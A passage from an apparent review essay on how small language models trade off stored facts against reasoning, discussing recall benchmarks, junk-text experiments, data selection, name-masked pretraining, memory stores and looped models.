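| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 48 | 23 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 87 | 60 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 95 | 80 | 17 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 95 | 88 | 31 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 97 | 96 | 51 | 26 | 3 | 1 |
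| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 97 | 96 | 62 | 26 | 10 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 71 billion | 98 | 99 | 84 | 71 | 30 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 99 | 99 | 96 | 89 | 64 | 23 |

A model with one to three billion parameters retains most of the common facts in the first two tiers and little beyond them. A model with 8 billion parameters retains about half of the facts in tier 3 and a quarter of those in tier 4. Practically no small model retains the facts in tier 5.

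Across all seven tiers, ten times as many parameters add about 15.9 percentage points. The gain is much larger in the middle tiers, at 27.5 points in tier 3 and 29.7 in tier 4. It is only 7.2 points in tier 1, where nearly every model does well, and 2.2 in tier 7, where nearly every model fails.

Li used the reference models to define the tiers, which exaggerates how sharply those models' scores fall from one tier to the next. The smallest reference model, with 0.5 billion parameters, drops from 94% in tier 1 to 15% in tier 2. The 362-million-parameter SmolLM2, which was not used to set the tiers, scores 54% in tier 2. The table includes no reference models, so its more gradual declines are the better guide to how scores fall across tiers.

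Low scores in the hard tiers also mean very little. Gemma 3 with 268 million parameters scores 17% in tier 5 but only 8% in tier 3, and it surely hasn't learned obscure facts better than less obscure ones. Half the questions in tier 5 ask for a computer scientist's field of research and one detail of their work. The scoring gives half a mark for the right field alone and doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a model can score points by guessing.

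Phi-3-mini does worse than its size would suggest. It has 3.8 billion parameters but averages 28.9% over the seven tiers, slightly less than SmolLM2, which averages 30.1% with 1.7 billion. This may be because Microsoft removed trivia from the training data, though many other models are as far from the trend.

Li also found that, across 78 questions about places and institutions, the share of models that answered correctly correlated at 0.77 with the number of views of the English Wikipedia page. The kind of fact also mattered. Among things with articles in at least 16 languages, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding or opening year only 47% of the time. For obscure things, the two figures were 30% and 26%. Texts about a famous bridge name it, but only a few give its opening year.

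Li concludes that each fact has to appear often enough on its own, however famous its subject. This agrees with the estimate at the start of this section, although Li inferred the frequencies from measures such as page views and didn't count them in training text.

### Newer small models reason better but don't know more

Li's finding that newer models know no more facts than older ones of the same size comes from 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, to which Li fitted

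accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months

The coefficient for size, β₁, was 0.149, or 14.9 percentage points of accuracy for every tenfold increase. The coefficient for time, β₂, was 0.0013, or 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to +0.33. Li compares this with the "densing law", a 2025 finding that the number of parameters needed for a given score halves every 3.5 months. If facts followed this law, accuracy would rise by 14.9 × log₁₀(2) / 3.5, or about 1.3 points a month. The data rule this out, because 1.3 is far above the interval's upper limit of 0.33.

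Li then ran the same kind of fit on developers' published scores for four other tests. MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, contain exam questions on many subjects. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions.

| Test | Models | Gain per month at a fixed size (points) | Gain per year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | 100 | 0.13 | 1.6 |
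| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 | 7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 | 24 |

At a given model size, scores have risen faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. Scores on the two purely factual tests have barely changed, although the SimpleQA figure is weak evidence by itself because it covers only ten models. Some of the gain on the reasoning tests may come from developers training their models on similar questions.

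A gain of 0.13 points a month is about what a model would get from growing 1.3 times larger each year, or about 1.8 times at the top of the confidence interval. Under the densing law, the figure would be nearly 11 times. The scores may also be biased, because a model that declines to answer a question scores zero on it. Li found that newer versions of some commercial models decline much more often than their predecessors. If newer open models do the same, they may know somewhat more than their scores suggest.

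Developers presumably improved their training text over these three years, and any benefit to small models appears far more in their skills than in the number of facts they hold. This gives some support to the view that core capabilities are what better data can improve. However, reasoning improved without any visible loss of factual knowledge, so the gains don't seem to have come from removing facts.

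### Memorising faster, generalising more slowly

Larger models also memorise faster, which isn't always an advantage. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) made up eight things with nonsense names and arranged them in a family tree, so that things on the same branch shared properties. They mixed sentences about them into the continued training of existing models, including Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which had all been trained on the same text in the same order.

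In the text, one property appeared with only one of two close relatives. For example, the text included "bisder chubbles bragely" but never paired that property with bisder's sibling, ruper. The researchers then measured how much more log-probability a model assigned to ruper having this property than to ruper having properties of more distant things. They call this difference the induction advantage. It should be positive if the model has learned the family tree, much as a person who hears that robins have some unusual bone will expect sparrows to have it too.

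With the same amount of training text, larger Pythia models memorised the stated facts faster but had a smaller induction advantage. The difference was clearest between the smallest and largest models. In the OLMo 2 family, too, the 1-billion-parameter model had a larger induction advantage than the 7-billion-parameter model. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can store each fact separately so quickly that it has little need for the categories, while storing what the relatives have in common is easier for a small model. This is similar to the idea that networks trained on more text than they can hold have to learn the patterns that passages share.

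The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Faster memorisation and weaker induction occurred together, but the experiment didn't vary one to measure its effect on the other. It is also debatable whether the larger models did worse, because the training text never said that ruper had the property, so a model that doesn't infer it isn't making a mistake.

This result seems to contradict *Why Larger Models Learn More*, where the larger models were better at finding a hidden rule. The difference may come from how often the models saw the material. In that study the examples were often so rare that a model had to remember them for many steps before it could work out the rule, and small models forgot them in between. Sobotka and colleagues put their invented facts into every batch for 5,000 steps, so even the smallest model had no gap in which to forget them. Fast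 memorisation may help a model generalise when examples are rare, but make generalising unnecessary when they are frequent. Even after this much repetition, the models lost the taxonomy once the researchers stopped adding the sentences.

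## What junk text does to the storage of useful facts

The networks that stored 2 bits per parameter trained only on useful biographies. Web text contains a lot that isn't worth learning, such as the serial number of a random product. To see how such text affects the storage of useful facts, Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their biography test with junk mixed in.

One token in eight came from biographies of N people whose facts counted as useful. The rest came from the junk, biographies of 100 million other invented people. Both groups had the same kinds of facts in the same sentence templates, so they could not be told apart by style. Each 512-token training passage held either useful or junk biographies, though mixing the two within a passage gave similar results. At the end, the researchers counted only the bits the network had stored about the N people.

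Each person in the useful data appeared 100 times in training, with or without the junk. Adding the junk made the run eight times as long, yet the network stored up to 20 times less about these people.

Longer training recovered much of the loss. The paper gives each result as a factor below the junk-free level for 100 exposures, which is about 1 bit per parameter. Converted into bits per parameter, the results are roughly these:

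| Exposures per useful person | Training tokens (junk-free run at 100 exposures = 1) | Stored with junk | Stored without junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 300 | 24 | 0.33 | between 1 and 2 |
| 600 | 48 | 0.67 | between 1 and 2 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 0.77 | 2 |

The recovery looks more complete than it is because the baseline had only a tenth of the exposures. At 1,000 exposures, the network is 1.3 times below that baseline, but it is 2.6 times worse than a junk-free network that also had 1,000 exposures.

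At 0.05 bits per parameter, a network of 100 million parameters can store facts about roughly 94,000 people, compared with 1.9 million at 1 bit. This comparison extrapolates a little, because the runs with junk text never included more than 1 million people in the useful data, and the 1,000-exposure runs stopped at 200,000 to save compute.

Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the drop. For the 100-exposure runs with junk, Allen-Zhu and Li tried three to five learning rates for each dataset and reported the best. They deliberately spent less effort tuning the runs that came out well.

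### Mostly slower learning

In the storage version of the claim, junk fills the network. This junk contained more than enough information to do that. The attributes of 100 million people come to about 4.8 billion bits, which would take 2.4 billion parameters to store at 2 bits per parameter, several times more than the largest network in the capacity tests had.

Storing the junk would have done little to reduce the network's loss. The benefit of storing a fact depends on how often it appears, and with 200,000 people in the useful text, each one appears about 70 times as often as each person in the junk. A network that minimised its loss would store the facts about all the people in the useful text before it stored any of the junk.

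The junk people also appeared too rarely for the network to learn much about them. Allen-Zhu and Li say the network learned a negligible amount from the junk, because each junk person appears only 0.2 times on average in a run with 200,000 useful people. That figure seems to omit the ratio of seven junk biographies to every useful one. With the ratio included, each junk person appears 1.4 times on average in that run, and 7 times in the largest run, which has 1 million useful people. Their conclusion still seems right for the 100-exposure runs, since even 100 exposures are only enough for a network to reach half its capacity.

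More training on the same mixture raised the amount of useful information stored about 15-fold, which is further evidence that junk doesn't permanently use up the network's capacity.

The idea that junk only wastes training steps doesn't fit well either. If that were all it did, a perfect filter that keeps one token in eight would have a compute multiplier of 8. Here the multiplier is more than 80, because the network stayed below the junk-free result even with 80 times as many tokens. So each junk biography must also have made the useful ones harder to learn.

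Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test why junk text has this effect. One likely cause is forgetting. *Why Larger Models Learn More* found that narrow networks lost a rare task between its appearances. With 200,000 people to learn useful facts about and the batch size of these runs, about 700 training steps pass between two appearances of the same person without junk, and about 5,500 with it. During those steps, the network keeps adjusting its parameters towards the birthdays and employers of people in the junk text. Since these values are random, the adjustments roughly cancel out over many people, but each one can disturb something the network has only half learned.

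Shared first names make this worse. The 160 million possible names combine three parts, which have 400, 400 and 1,000 options. If the first name is one of the parts with 400 options, each Anya in the useful data shares her first name with about 250,000 Anyas in the junk data. Until the network learns to recognise full names, most of what it associates with "Anya" is wrong.

Some of the damage at 1,000 exposures could still come from junk taking up storage space. With 200,000 useful people, each junk person has appeared about 14 times by then, and the researchers don't report how much the networks had stored about the junk people. The amount of useful information stored was also still rising with more exposures, so we don't know whether it would eventually have reached 2 bits.

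Allen-Zhu and Li give one loss factor for each number of exposures, with no breakdown by network size, so their experiment doesn't show that junk hurts small networks more. If the same factor applies at every size, junk reduces the capacity of large and small networks by the same proportion. But a builder with spare hardware can make up for a 2.6-fold loss by using a network 2.6 times larger, which isn't an option when the model has to fit on a phone.

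The 20-fold loss is also probably close to a worst case for facts with 100 exposures. Real junk often looks different from an encyclopedia article, so a network can learn to treat the two differently, but in this experiment they looked the same. The loss should also be smaller for very common facts. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a single pass over Common Crawl might show a network the capital of the United States a million times. The facts most at risk are those that appear often enough for a network to learn them from clean text, but not often enough for it to learn them when junk is mixed in.

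### Repetitive junk and marked text

Two variations on the experiment support the view that the main problem is interference. In one, the junk, which made up seven-eighths of the training text, described only 1,000 people instead of 100 million. This imitates a web full of variations on "da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa". The network stored as much about the useful people at 100 exposures as it did without junk.

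When the junk repeats facts about the same 1,000 people, as many tokens pass between two appearances of a useful person as with random junk, so the length of the gap can't fully explain why random junk does more harm. What the network does during the gap must also matter. All the facts about the 1,000 people come to about 65,000 bits, which take up roughly 32,000 parameters. In a run with 200,000 useful people, each of the 1,000 appears about 140,000 times, so the network learns them almost at once. After that, its errors on them are close to zero and the updates barely change its parameters. Random junk keeps introducing new people, so the network keeps making errors and its parameters keep changing.

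Repetitive text still wastes compute, since the run was eight times as long. This is the one case where wasted training steps account for all the damage, and a perfect filter would have a compute multiplier of 8. The result also suggests that some kinds of low-value web text do more harm than others. A million pages that restate the same few facts waste steps, while a million pages of unique product codes also slow down the learning of everything else. However, the test covered repeated facts in varied wording, not exact copies of the same page.

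In the other variation, Allen-Zhu and Li used the random junk again but put a special token at the start of every useful biography, with no explanation of what it meant. With 100 exposures, the loss in storage capacity fell from 20-fold to 2-fold, so the network stored about 0.5 bits per parameter instead of 0.05. With 300 exposures, it stored 1 bit per parameter, the same as in the junk-free run, compared with 0.33 bits without the token.

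The marker most likely works because it helps the network tell junk people from useful ones. The best prediction is the stored answer for a useful person and an even guess over all cities and employers for a junk person. Without the marker, the network has to recognise the whole name before it can tell which applies, and it gets a large penalty whenever it makes a confident guess about a junk person. With the marker, it can learn early on to guess evenly in unmarked text, so the updates from junk interfere less with its predictions in marked text.

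Adding one token to each useful biography removed most of the damage, even though the network and the junk text were the same. This further weakens the explanation that junk harms the model by using up its storage.

Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that builders could do the same with web addresses, by putting a site's domain name, such as "wikipedia.org", in front of all text from that site. A network could then learn on its own which sites contain useful facts. Marking the junk instead also works in the experiment, but they consider it impractical because real junk comes from so many sites.

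Real web domains would be much less reliable markers than the one in the experiment, which appeared on every useful biography and on none of the junk. Large sites host both good and bad pages. Users' questions also come without a marker, so the practical gain depends on whether the network can recall the facts without one. When compute is short, a good filter is better than a marker, because the marked run needed 24 times as many tokens as the junk-free run to store the same amount. A marker does let a builder keep all the text, which helps if they don't fully trust the filter.

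### Varied wording and irrelevant details

Even in a useful biography, the exact wording isn't worth storing. Networks trained on 1,000 differently worded biographies of each person stored slightly more knowledge per parameter than networks trained on one fixed biography repeated 1,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a network trained repeatedly on the same text wastes capacity on memorising sentence structures.

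A rough calculation suggests that the network wastes less capacity on wording than it could. Each biography uses one of 50 templates for each of six sentences, in one of 720 orders, so its wording contains about 43 bits. The facts about a person, including the name, contain about 53 bits. If the network had stored all the wording within the same 2 bits per parameter, only about 1.1 bits per parameter would have remained for the facts. The actual drop was slight, so either the network didn't store most of the wording, or it has some room that it can use for wording but not for facts.

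Builders who use a language model to rewrite their training text don't need a much larger network to store the result. Rewriting a page 40 times gives 40 times as much text, but the rewrites repeat the same facts. In the test with 40 Llama 2 versions of each biography, capacity fell only slightly.

The researchers attribute the drop to the irrelevant details that Llama 2 added, which usually differed between versions. The network trained on the 40 versions 25 times, so a detail in only one version appeared 25 times, compared with 1,000 for the person's birthday. A network with no spare capacity should mostly not store such details, which may be why the drop was small. The drop is still a reason to tell the rewriting model not to embellish.

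Irrelevant details alone don't obviously explain why the drop was larger for smaller networks. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that small networks have more trouble with varied English, but they didn't test this. The networks were also tiny. The largest rewritten dataset covered 1 million people, which at 2 bits per parameter fills a network of about 27 million parameters. The result is relevant to the smallest language models, but it's weak evidence about models with a billion parameters or more.

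### Training on fewer facts to retain more

Junk biographies are an artificial case, because nobody would want the facts in them. A more common problem is having more useful facts than a network can store. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) show in *Cram Less to Fit More*, a paper from Apple, that such a network can store more facts if it trains on fewer of them.

Their starting point is that once the facts in the training text contain more information than the network can store, the network gets fewer facts right than its capacity would allow. A made-up example shows how this can happen. A network has room for 100 million bits, and its training text contains 10 million facts of 20 bits each, twice as much as it can hold. If it stores 10 bits about every fact, each answer is still one of about 1,000 equally likely options, and the network gets only about 10,000 facts right. If it instead stores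 half of the facts completely and nothing about the others, it gets 5 million right. The loss, averaged over all the facts, is the same in both cases, so training doesn't favor the more useful arrangement. If half of the facts are removed from the text, the network can reach the lowest loss only by storing all the rest completely.

The example also shows why capacity in bits can mislead someone building a model. Both networks store 100 million bits, so they are equally good by the formula from the biography tests.

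Ye and colleagues find that the shortfall is worse when some facts are much more common than others, as on the web. The common facts get far more exposures than they need, and many of the others get too few. To address this, they select training data to limit the number of facts and even out how often they appear, using only the network's loss. Loss is a sensible guide because if it stays high on a fact however often the fact appears, the network isn't learning that fact, and if it is already close to zero, further repetition would help little. In a plain-language summary of *Cram Less to Fit More*, the researchers say that the method skips facts that take up space without being learnable and puts more emphasis on rare facts that the network can learn.

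On partly synthetic datasets whose facts are hard to guess, the selection method raised the number of facts recalled correctly to the limit set by the network's capacity. The method was also used to train a GPT-2-style network of 110 million parameters from scratch on a version of Wikipedia with annotated facts. This network memorised 1.3 times as many facts about entities as it did with standard training, matching a network of 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset.

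The small network trained on selected data matched a network more than ten times its size, but that larger network had memorised only about 1.3 times as many facts as the small one did with standard training. At a fixed number of bits per parameter, a full network of that size should hold more than ten times as many. The larger network was probably far from full because it had seen the rarer facts too few times to learn them. Extra size therefore helped little in this setting, which makes the match less impressive. The comparison also doesn't show how much selection would have helped the larger network, which trained on all the data.

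Still, the Wikipedia result is better evidence for the storage version than the junk experiment is, because leaving out some clean text let a small network learn more of the rest. It doesn't support the displacement version, under which general language ability should have improved. The network learned more facts, and Ye and colleagues say that its general language ability didn't suffer.

A theorem gives another reason to limit the number of facts. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, look at a network that has to accept true claims and reject false ones, where the true claims are random and make up a tiny share of all the plausible ones. If it stores on average r bits per true fact and accepts every true claim, then

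share of false claims accepted ≥ 2^(−r)

A network with 10 million bits of storage and 2 million facts to store has 5 bits per fact and must accept at least 3% of false claims. With 1 million facts, it has 10 bits per fact, and the minimum falls to 0.1%. Halving the number of facts squares the minimum error rate. The network could also lower the rate by rejecting some true claims, but then it loses facts anyway, with less control over which ones. Real facts are partly predictable, so a real network can do better than this bound suggests.

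Facts also compete for space with useful patterns. Xu and colleagues trained networks of 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters on basic facts and on facts that follow from them by a rule, much as a father's mother is a grandmother. They held the number of facts constant and raised the number of rules from 16 to 256 and then 6,400. At a given size, networks that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more false basic facts. The researchers also varied the share of rule-derived facts in the training text. The small and medium networks usually made the fewest errors at an intermediate share, while the share mattered less for the larger ones.

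This is one of the few direct signs in these experiments that a smaller network needs a more careful mixture. But it comes from three-token sequences instead of prose, and even the largest network, with 18.4 million parameters, is far smaller than the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2. The researchers call the evidence qualitative because they didn't measure how many bits went to rules and how many to facts. They also describe earlier work mixing random facts with a source of complex, structured text. Changing the proportions changed how much the loss fell for each unit of capacity used on either source, and at some proportions the best split of capacity shifted abruptly. If web text behaves the same way, a small change in a filter's strictness could greatly change which facts a small model learns.

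## Whether leaving out facts makes a small model reason better

Xu and colleagues found signs that rules and facts compete for space in very small networks, but this is not enough to establish the phi-3 argument. If facts displace skills, a model trained on fewer facts should reason better. The gain should be largest in the smallest networks, because the same text fills more of their capacity, and a network with plenty of spare room should gain nothing.

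In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a "cognitive core", a model of perhaps a billion parameters that lacks encyclopedic knowledge but can think and look up facts when it needs them. It would still know the basics, because a model that had to look up everything couldn't reason far on its own.

Karpathy had already pointed out the main obstacle in a 2024 post. Demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in training text, so deleting a page to remove its trivia also removes its reasoning. He expected that large models would have to rewrite the text into a better form before small models could learn to think from it.

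### Maths and code against exam knowledge

Zhao and colleagues report a trade-off between reasoning and knowledge in their MobileLLM-R1 models, which have 140, 360 and 950 million parameters. After pretraining, they tuned the models on general instructions and then on worked solutions in maths, science or code. They write that adding maths or code often lowers scores on the MMLU exam questions, "particularly in smaller models with limited capacity".

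These are the scores for different choices of worked solutions. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming tasks.

| Worked solutions | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 62.2 | 3.4 | 45.6 |
| Maths | 68.2 | 0.0 | 43.1 |
| Code | 31.0 | 12.0 | 39.9 |
| Maths and code | 65.6 | 10.9 | 40.4 |
| All three | 68.5 | 13.7 | 43.7 |

The scores match those of the 950-million-parameter model. The researchers give no breakdown for the other two sizes and consider MMLU scores unreliable below 150 million parameters, so no figures support the remark about smaller models. The table also has no row for a model tuned on instructions alone, so it shows only how much lower the scores are with maths or code than with science, and science solutions probably teach some of the knowledge MMLU tests. Small gaps are not reliable, since the paper lists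 the full recipe's MMLU score as 43.7 in one place and 44.0 in another, but the 5.7-point gap between code and science looks like a real difference.

Ordinary forgetting could also cause the loss of facts, even without a shortage of capacity. Training on millions of maths and code solutions after pretraining can overwrite facts that the network had room for. Mixing some general text into the tuning data might prevent this.

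The models' scores before this tuning are more relevant to the question. The 140-million-parameter MobileLLM-R1 scored 16.3% on GSM8K, against 1.8% for SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters. On the average of eight commonsense tests, it scored 44.3%, against SmolLM2's 50.7%. At about 360 million parameters, the maths scores were 39.4% and 5.0%, and the commonsense scores 51.0% and 56.6%. So the models trained on more maths scored lower on common sense, and the gap was slightly larger at the smaller size, 6.4 points against 5.6. But the two families differ in much more than their share of maths. For example, the last stage of MobileLLM-R1's training included GSM8K's practice questions. The 360-million-parameter MobileLLM-R1 also did slightly better on MMLU than its SmolLM2 counterpart, which doesn't look like a loss of knowledge.

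In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model from scratch on a set of text sources, then repeated the run several times with one source missing each time. They measured the loss on samples of code, maths and general knowledge. Leaving out Wikipedia made little difference to maths or code. If its facts had been taking up capacity needed for maths, the model should have become clearly better at maths without them. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages filtered for educational value, did the most damage to all three abilities. This fits Karpathy's remark, because general web pages taught the model skills along with facts. However, these runs were short, at about 50 GPU-hours for each source against about 28,000 for full pretraining, so the networks may never have been full enough for facts to displace skills.

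### Pretraining on text without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, removed facts directly. They used software to substitute placeholders for the names of people, places, organisations, products, events and so on in ordinary text. "Barack Obama was born in" becomes something like "Person74 was born in". A name keeps its placeholder throughout a document but gets a new one in the next document. A network can follow who did what within a document, but it can't connect facts about Obama from different documents. The software left numbers and dates alone and missed 10 to 13% of the names.

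This tests displacement better than an ordinary filter does, because every sentence stays in the text along with whatever reasoning it contains. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the original text and one on the altered version. The models had 135 million to 3 billion parameters, and the text was 2.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they also used 10 and 20 billion tokens of more varied text. They then tuned both models in each pair on the practice questions of each benchmark. For the models trained without names, the same software replaced names in the test questions with placeholders and restored them in the answers.

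The table below gives the results at 2.5 billion tokens. FEVER tests whether a model can tell if a piece of evidence supports a claim, and its F1 score combines how often the model's verdicts are right with how many of the correct verdicts it finds. The last column averages three tests of everyday knowledge and simple inference.

| Parameters | Facts recalled without any text, original → no names (%) | Gain on FEVER from removing names (F1 points) | Gain on commonsense tests (points) |
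|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 12.5 → 0.7 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| 360 million | 20.8 → 1.2 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 1 billion | 34.5 → 3.7 | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 34.7 → 3.9 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 → 3.8 | 7.4 | 5.2 |

(The paper's text gives the largest FEVER gain as 7.8 points, but its own results include this 9.4 and a 9.8 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model at 10 billion tokens.)

The models lost nearly all their recall and improved on everything else in the table, but something other than freed capacity must be producing most of the gain. If freed capacity were the main cause, as the phi-3 argument implies, the smallest models should have gained the most, but the two smallest gained the least. The largest model had more parameters than its training text had tokens, so at 2 bits per parameter it could store 2.4 bits about every token. It can hardly have been short of capacity, and it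 still gained 5.2 points on the commonsense tests.

The likeliest candidate is a habit of reading. When names are placeholders, the only way to predict the next one is to find it earlier on the page, so the network gets constant practice at using the text in front of it. Three of the researchers' further tests, on models trained on 2.5 billion tokens except where noted, point this way:

- They took an ordinary model that had already learned its facts and continued its training on text without names. It kept most of its recall, which fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, but its commonsense average rose from 55.6 to 58.9. A model trained without names from the start reached 60.8. Some of the rise may come from the extra training.
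- They replaced only half of the names. Recall dropped from 34.1% to 20.9%, and the commonsense average rose by just 0.3 points. Forgetting more than a third of its facts did almost nothing for the model.
- They swapped names for random names of the same type, which destroys true facts just as thoroughly. In the 10-billion-token setting, the score on questions with retrieved passages was 38.1, against 35.7 for ordinary text and 44.9 for placeholders. Shuffled names do fill the text with false facts, which may interfere with learning much as junk biographies do.

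The tests also don't cover much reasoning. They include no maths or code, and on SuperGLUE, a broader set of language-understanding tasks, the 1-billion-parameter model gained only 1.4 points on average. The ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model's reported loss of 0.95 on unseen text is strangely low for a model trained on 10 billion tokens, which makes comparisons with other models' training risky.

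The results are more encouraging for the half of the cognitive core that looks things up. With passages from a Wikipedia search, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained without names scored 44.9 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, against 35.7 for its ordinary counterpart. It gained more when the search had failed to find the right passage than when it had succeeded, possibly because it declined to answer more often (19% of the time against 11%). When each model could choose whether to search, the one without names searched for 56% of these questions and the ordinary one for 41%. A small model that knows little may therefore make better use of a search engine, even if it doesn't reason better.

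### A separate store for rare facts

To build its separate store for rare facts, *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, a paper from Apple, sorts 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 clusters, splits each of those into 16, and repeats this until there are four levels. Each cluster gets its own block of parameters. When the network processes a document, it loads the blocks for that document's clusters and adds them to the layers of a small base model. Training updates the base model on every document but each block only on documents about its topic, so unrelated text can't overwrite what the block has stored.

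The store works well for rare facts. A 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the correct atomic number for 17% of the chemical elements that appeared least often in its training text. With about 10% more parameters loaded from the store, it was right for 83% of them.

If displacement is real, the base model should also improve, because it no longer has to hold those facts. In one comparison that bears on this, the team took a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and trained it on 1.1 trillion more with the store attached. It then tested the model with a fixed general-purpose block of the same size replacing the topic blocks. The model averaged 55.5% on six tests of reading and common knowledge, against 53.2% for an ordinary 410-million-parameter model trained on 2.2 trillion tokens. The team calls the result preliminary and suggests that the store had taken over the rare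 knowledge.

Some of the 2.3-point gain comes from size, since the general-purpose block adds about 50 million parameters, or 12%. Going from 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters raised the same average from 52.3% to 61.2%, or about 5 points per doubling. At that rate, 12% more parameters would add about 0.8 points, so the store accounts for the other 1.5.

It is also doubtful that the base model lost its rare facts. On the team's tests of specific knowledge, it averaged 41.8% without the topic blocks, and the ordinary model averaged 41.1%. The extra parameters alone would account for that difference. A model that had moved its rare knowledge into a store should have scored lower than the ordinary one. The average includes tests that need little rare knowledge, such as choosing the most sensible ending to a description, so it could hide some loss.

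The team ran this comparison at only one model size, so it doesn't show whether smaller models benefit more. They left improving the base model's reasoning to future work.

### Reasoning without more storage

An ordinary language model sends each token through its stack of layers once, while a looped model feeds the output back through the same stack several times. This lets it do more computation on the same text with the same parameters. The models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and make up to four passes. After each pass, a small gate estimates whether another would help, so easy tokens can stop early.

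After training on 7.7 trillion tokens, these looped models matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. In the biography test, looping left storage at about 2 bits per parameter, but looped networks did much better at combining facts and at questions that take several steps. So a small model's reasoning can improve a great deal without leaving out facts or freeing storage. This suggests that too little computation per token limits small models' reasoning at least as much as too little storage does, although the benchmark comparisons involve models with different training data.

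The improvement requires more computation, since four passes take about four times as much as one. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared looped and ordinary networks that had used the same training compute. The looped networks generally beat ordinary ones of the same size, 1 billion parameters, but beat ordinary networks of 3 billion parameters less consistently. Looping seems to use computation to provide some of the benefit of having more parameters. This may still be worthwhile on a phone, where memory is the limit.

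### One network, a rule and its exceptions

A more basic question is whether a network can learn both a rule and its exceptions. Learning English past tenses requires both, since "jump" becomes "jumped" but "go" becomes "went". In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) built a version of this problem simple enough to solve exactly.

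Each training example is a list of d random numbers x with a label of +1 or −1. For most examples, the label follows a hidden rule, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and takes the sign. For the remaining share ε, a coin toss decides the label. These examples are the facts, and the network isn't told which ones they are. It has to apply the rule to new examples and return the coin-toss labels of the facts it was trained on.

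A linear network, with one weight for each input number, can't both learn the rule and memorise the coin-toss labels. If it found the exact rule, it would get half of the coin-toss labels wrong. Adjusting the penalty on large weights, called regularisation, can reduce one error at the expense of the other, but no setting makes both small.

Networks with many more parameters can do both. The theory covers networks whose first layer is random and fixed, and in the limit of great width only two properties of their units matter. One, μ₁, is the strength of the linear part of a unit's response, which carries the rule. The other, μ⋆, is the strength of everything else, which stores the exceptions. For networks that train on squared errors, the best balance is

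μ₁/μ⋆ = 1 / √(π / (2(1−ε)²) − 1)

At this ratio the network recalls every exception and learns the rule as well as any network of this kind can. The ratio is 1.03 when 10% of the examples are exceptions and 0.44 when 50% are, so the network needs a larger storage part when there are more exceptions. If the ratio is too high, the network needs regularisation to learn the rule well, and the regularisation makes it forget exceptions. If the ratio is too low, the network recalls everything but learns the rule badly.

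The same theory predicts what happens if someone deletes the exceptions. With α examples per input number and α large, the error on the rule is about

√(π − 2(1−ε)²) / (√2 × π × (1−ε)) × 1/√α

When 20% of the examples are exceptions, the error is 0.38/√α. Deleting the exceptions lowers it by 30%, to 0.27/√α, even though the network trains on 20% less data.

In this model, leaving out facts improves rule learning in networks with unlimited width, so the benefit can't come from freeing space. The exceptions do harm because they look exactly like the rule's examples and half of them contradict the rule. Wrongly labelled data does harm in the same way, and so, to some extent, do the junk biographies. Football results don't contradict any rule of grammar or arithmetic, so this isn't a reason to delete them.

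Farné and colleagues also tested networks that learn their own first layers, using real images. The networks had to learn a rule, telling cats from dogs, and memorize facts, which were random labels on 1,228 pictures of cars. With random, fixed layers, the version that was best at telling cats from dogs failed to recall many of the car labels. A trained four-layer network, the same size as the two-layer network it was compared with, recalled every car label at the setting where it was best at telling cats from dogs. The researchers don't claim that depth alone explains this. The test also required little storage, since 1,228 random labels come to 1,228 bits.

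### Facts that reasoning needs

The cognitive core can also fail because a model that knows how to chain steps together still needs to know what each step leads to. Under a fixed training budget, more training on worked reasoning leaves less for the facts that the reasoning uses.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, studied how to divide the budget. In their simplest set-up, a network learns single facts of the form "relation r takes you from A to B", and it also sees worked chains of several such steps. Every fact appears on its own, but some never appear inside a chain. The test uses chains that need those held-back facts. In a simplified network, the best weight for the single facts is

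β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), with z = L(1 − q)

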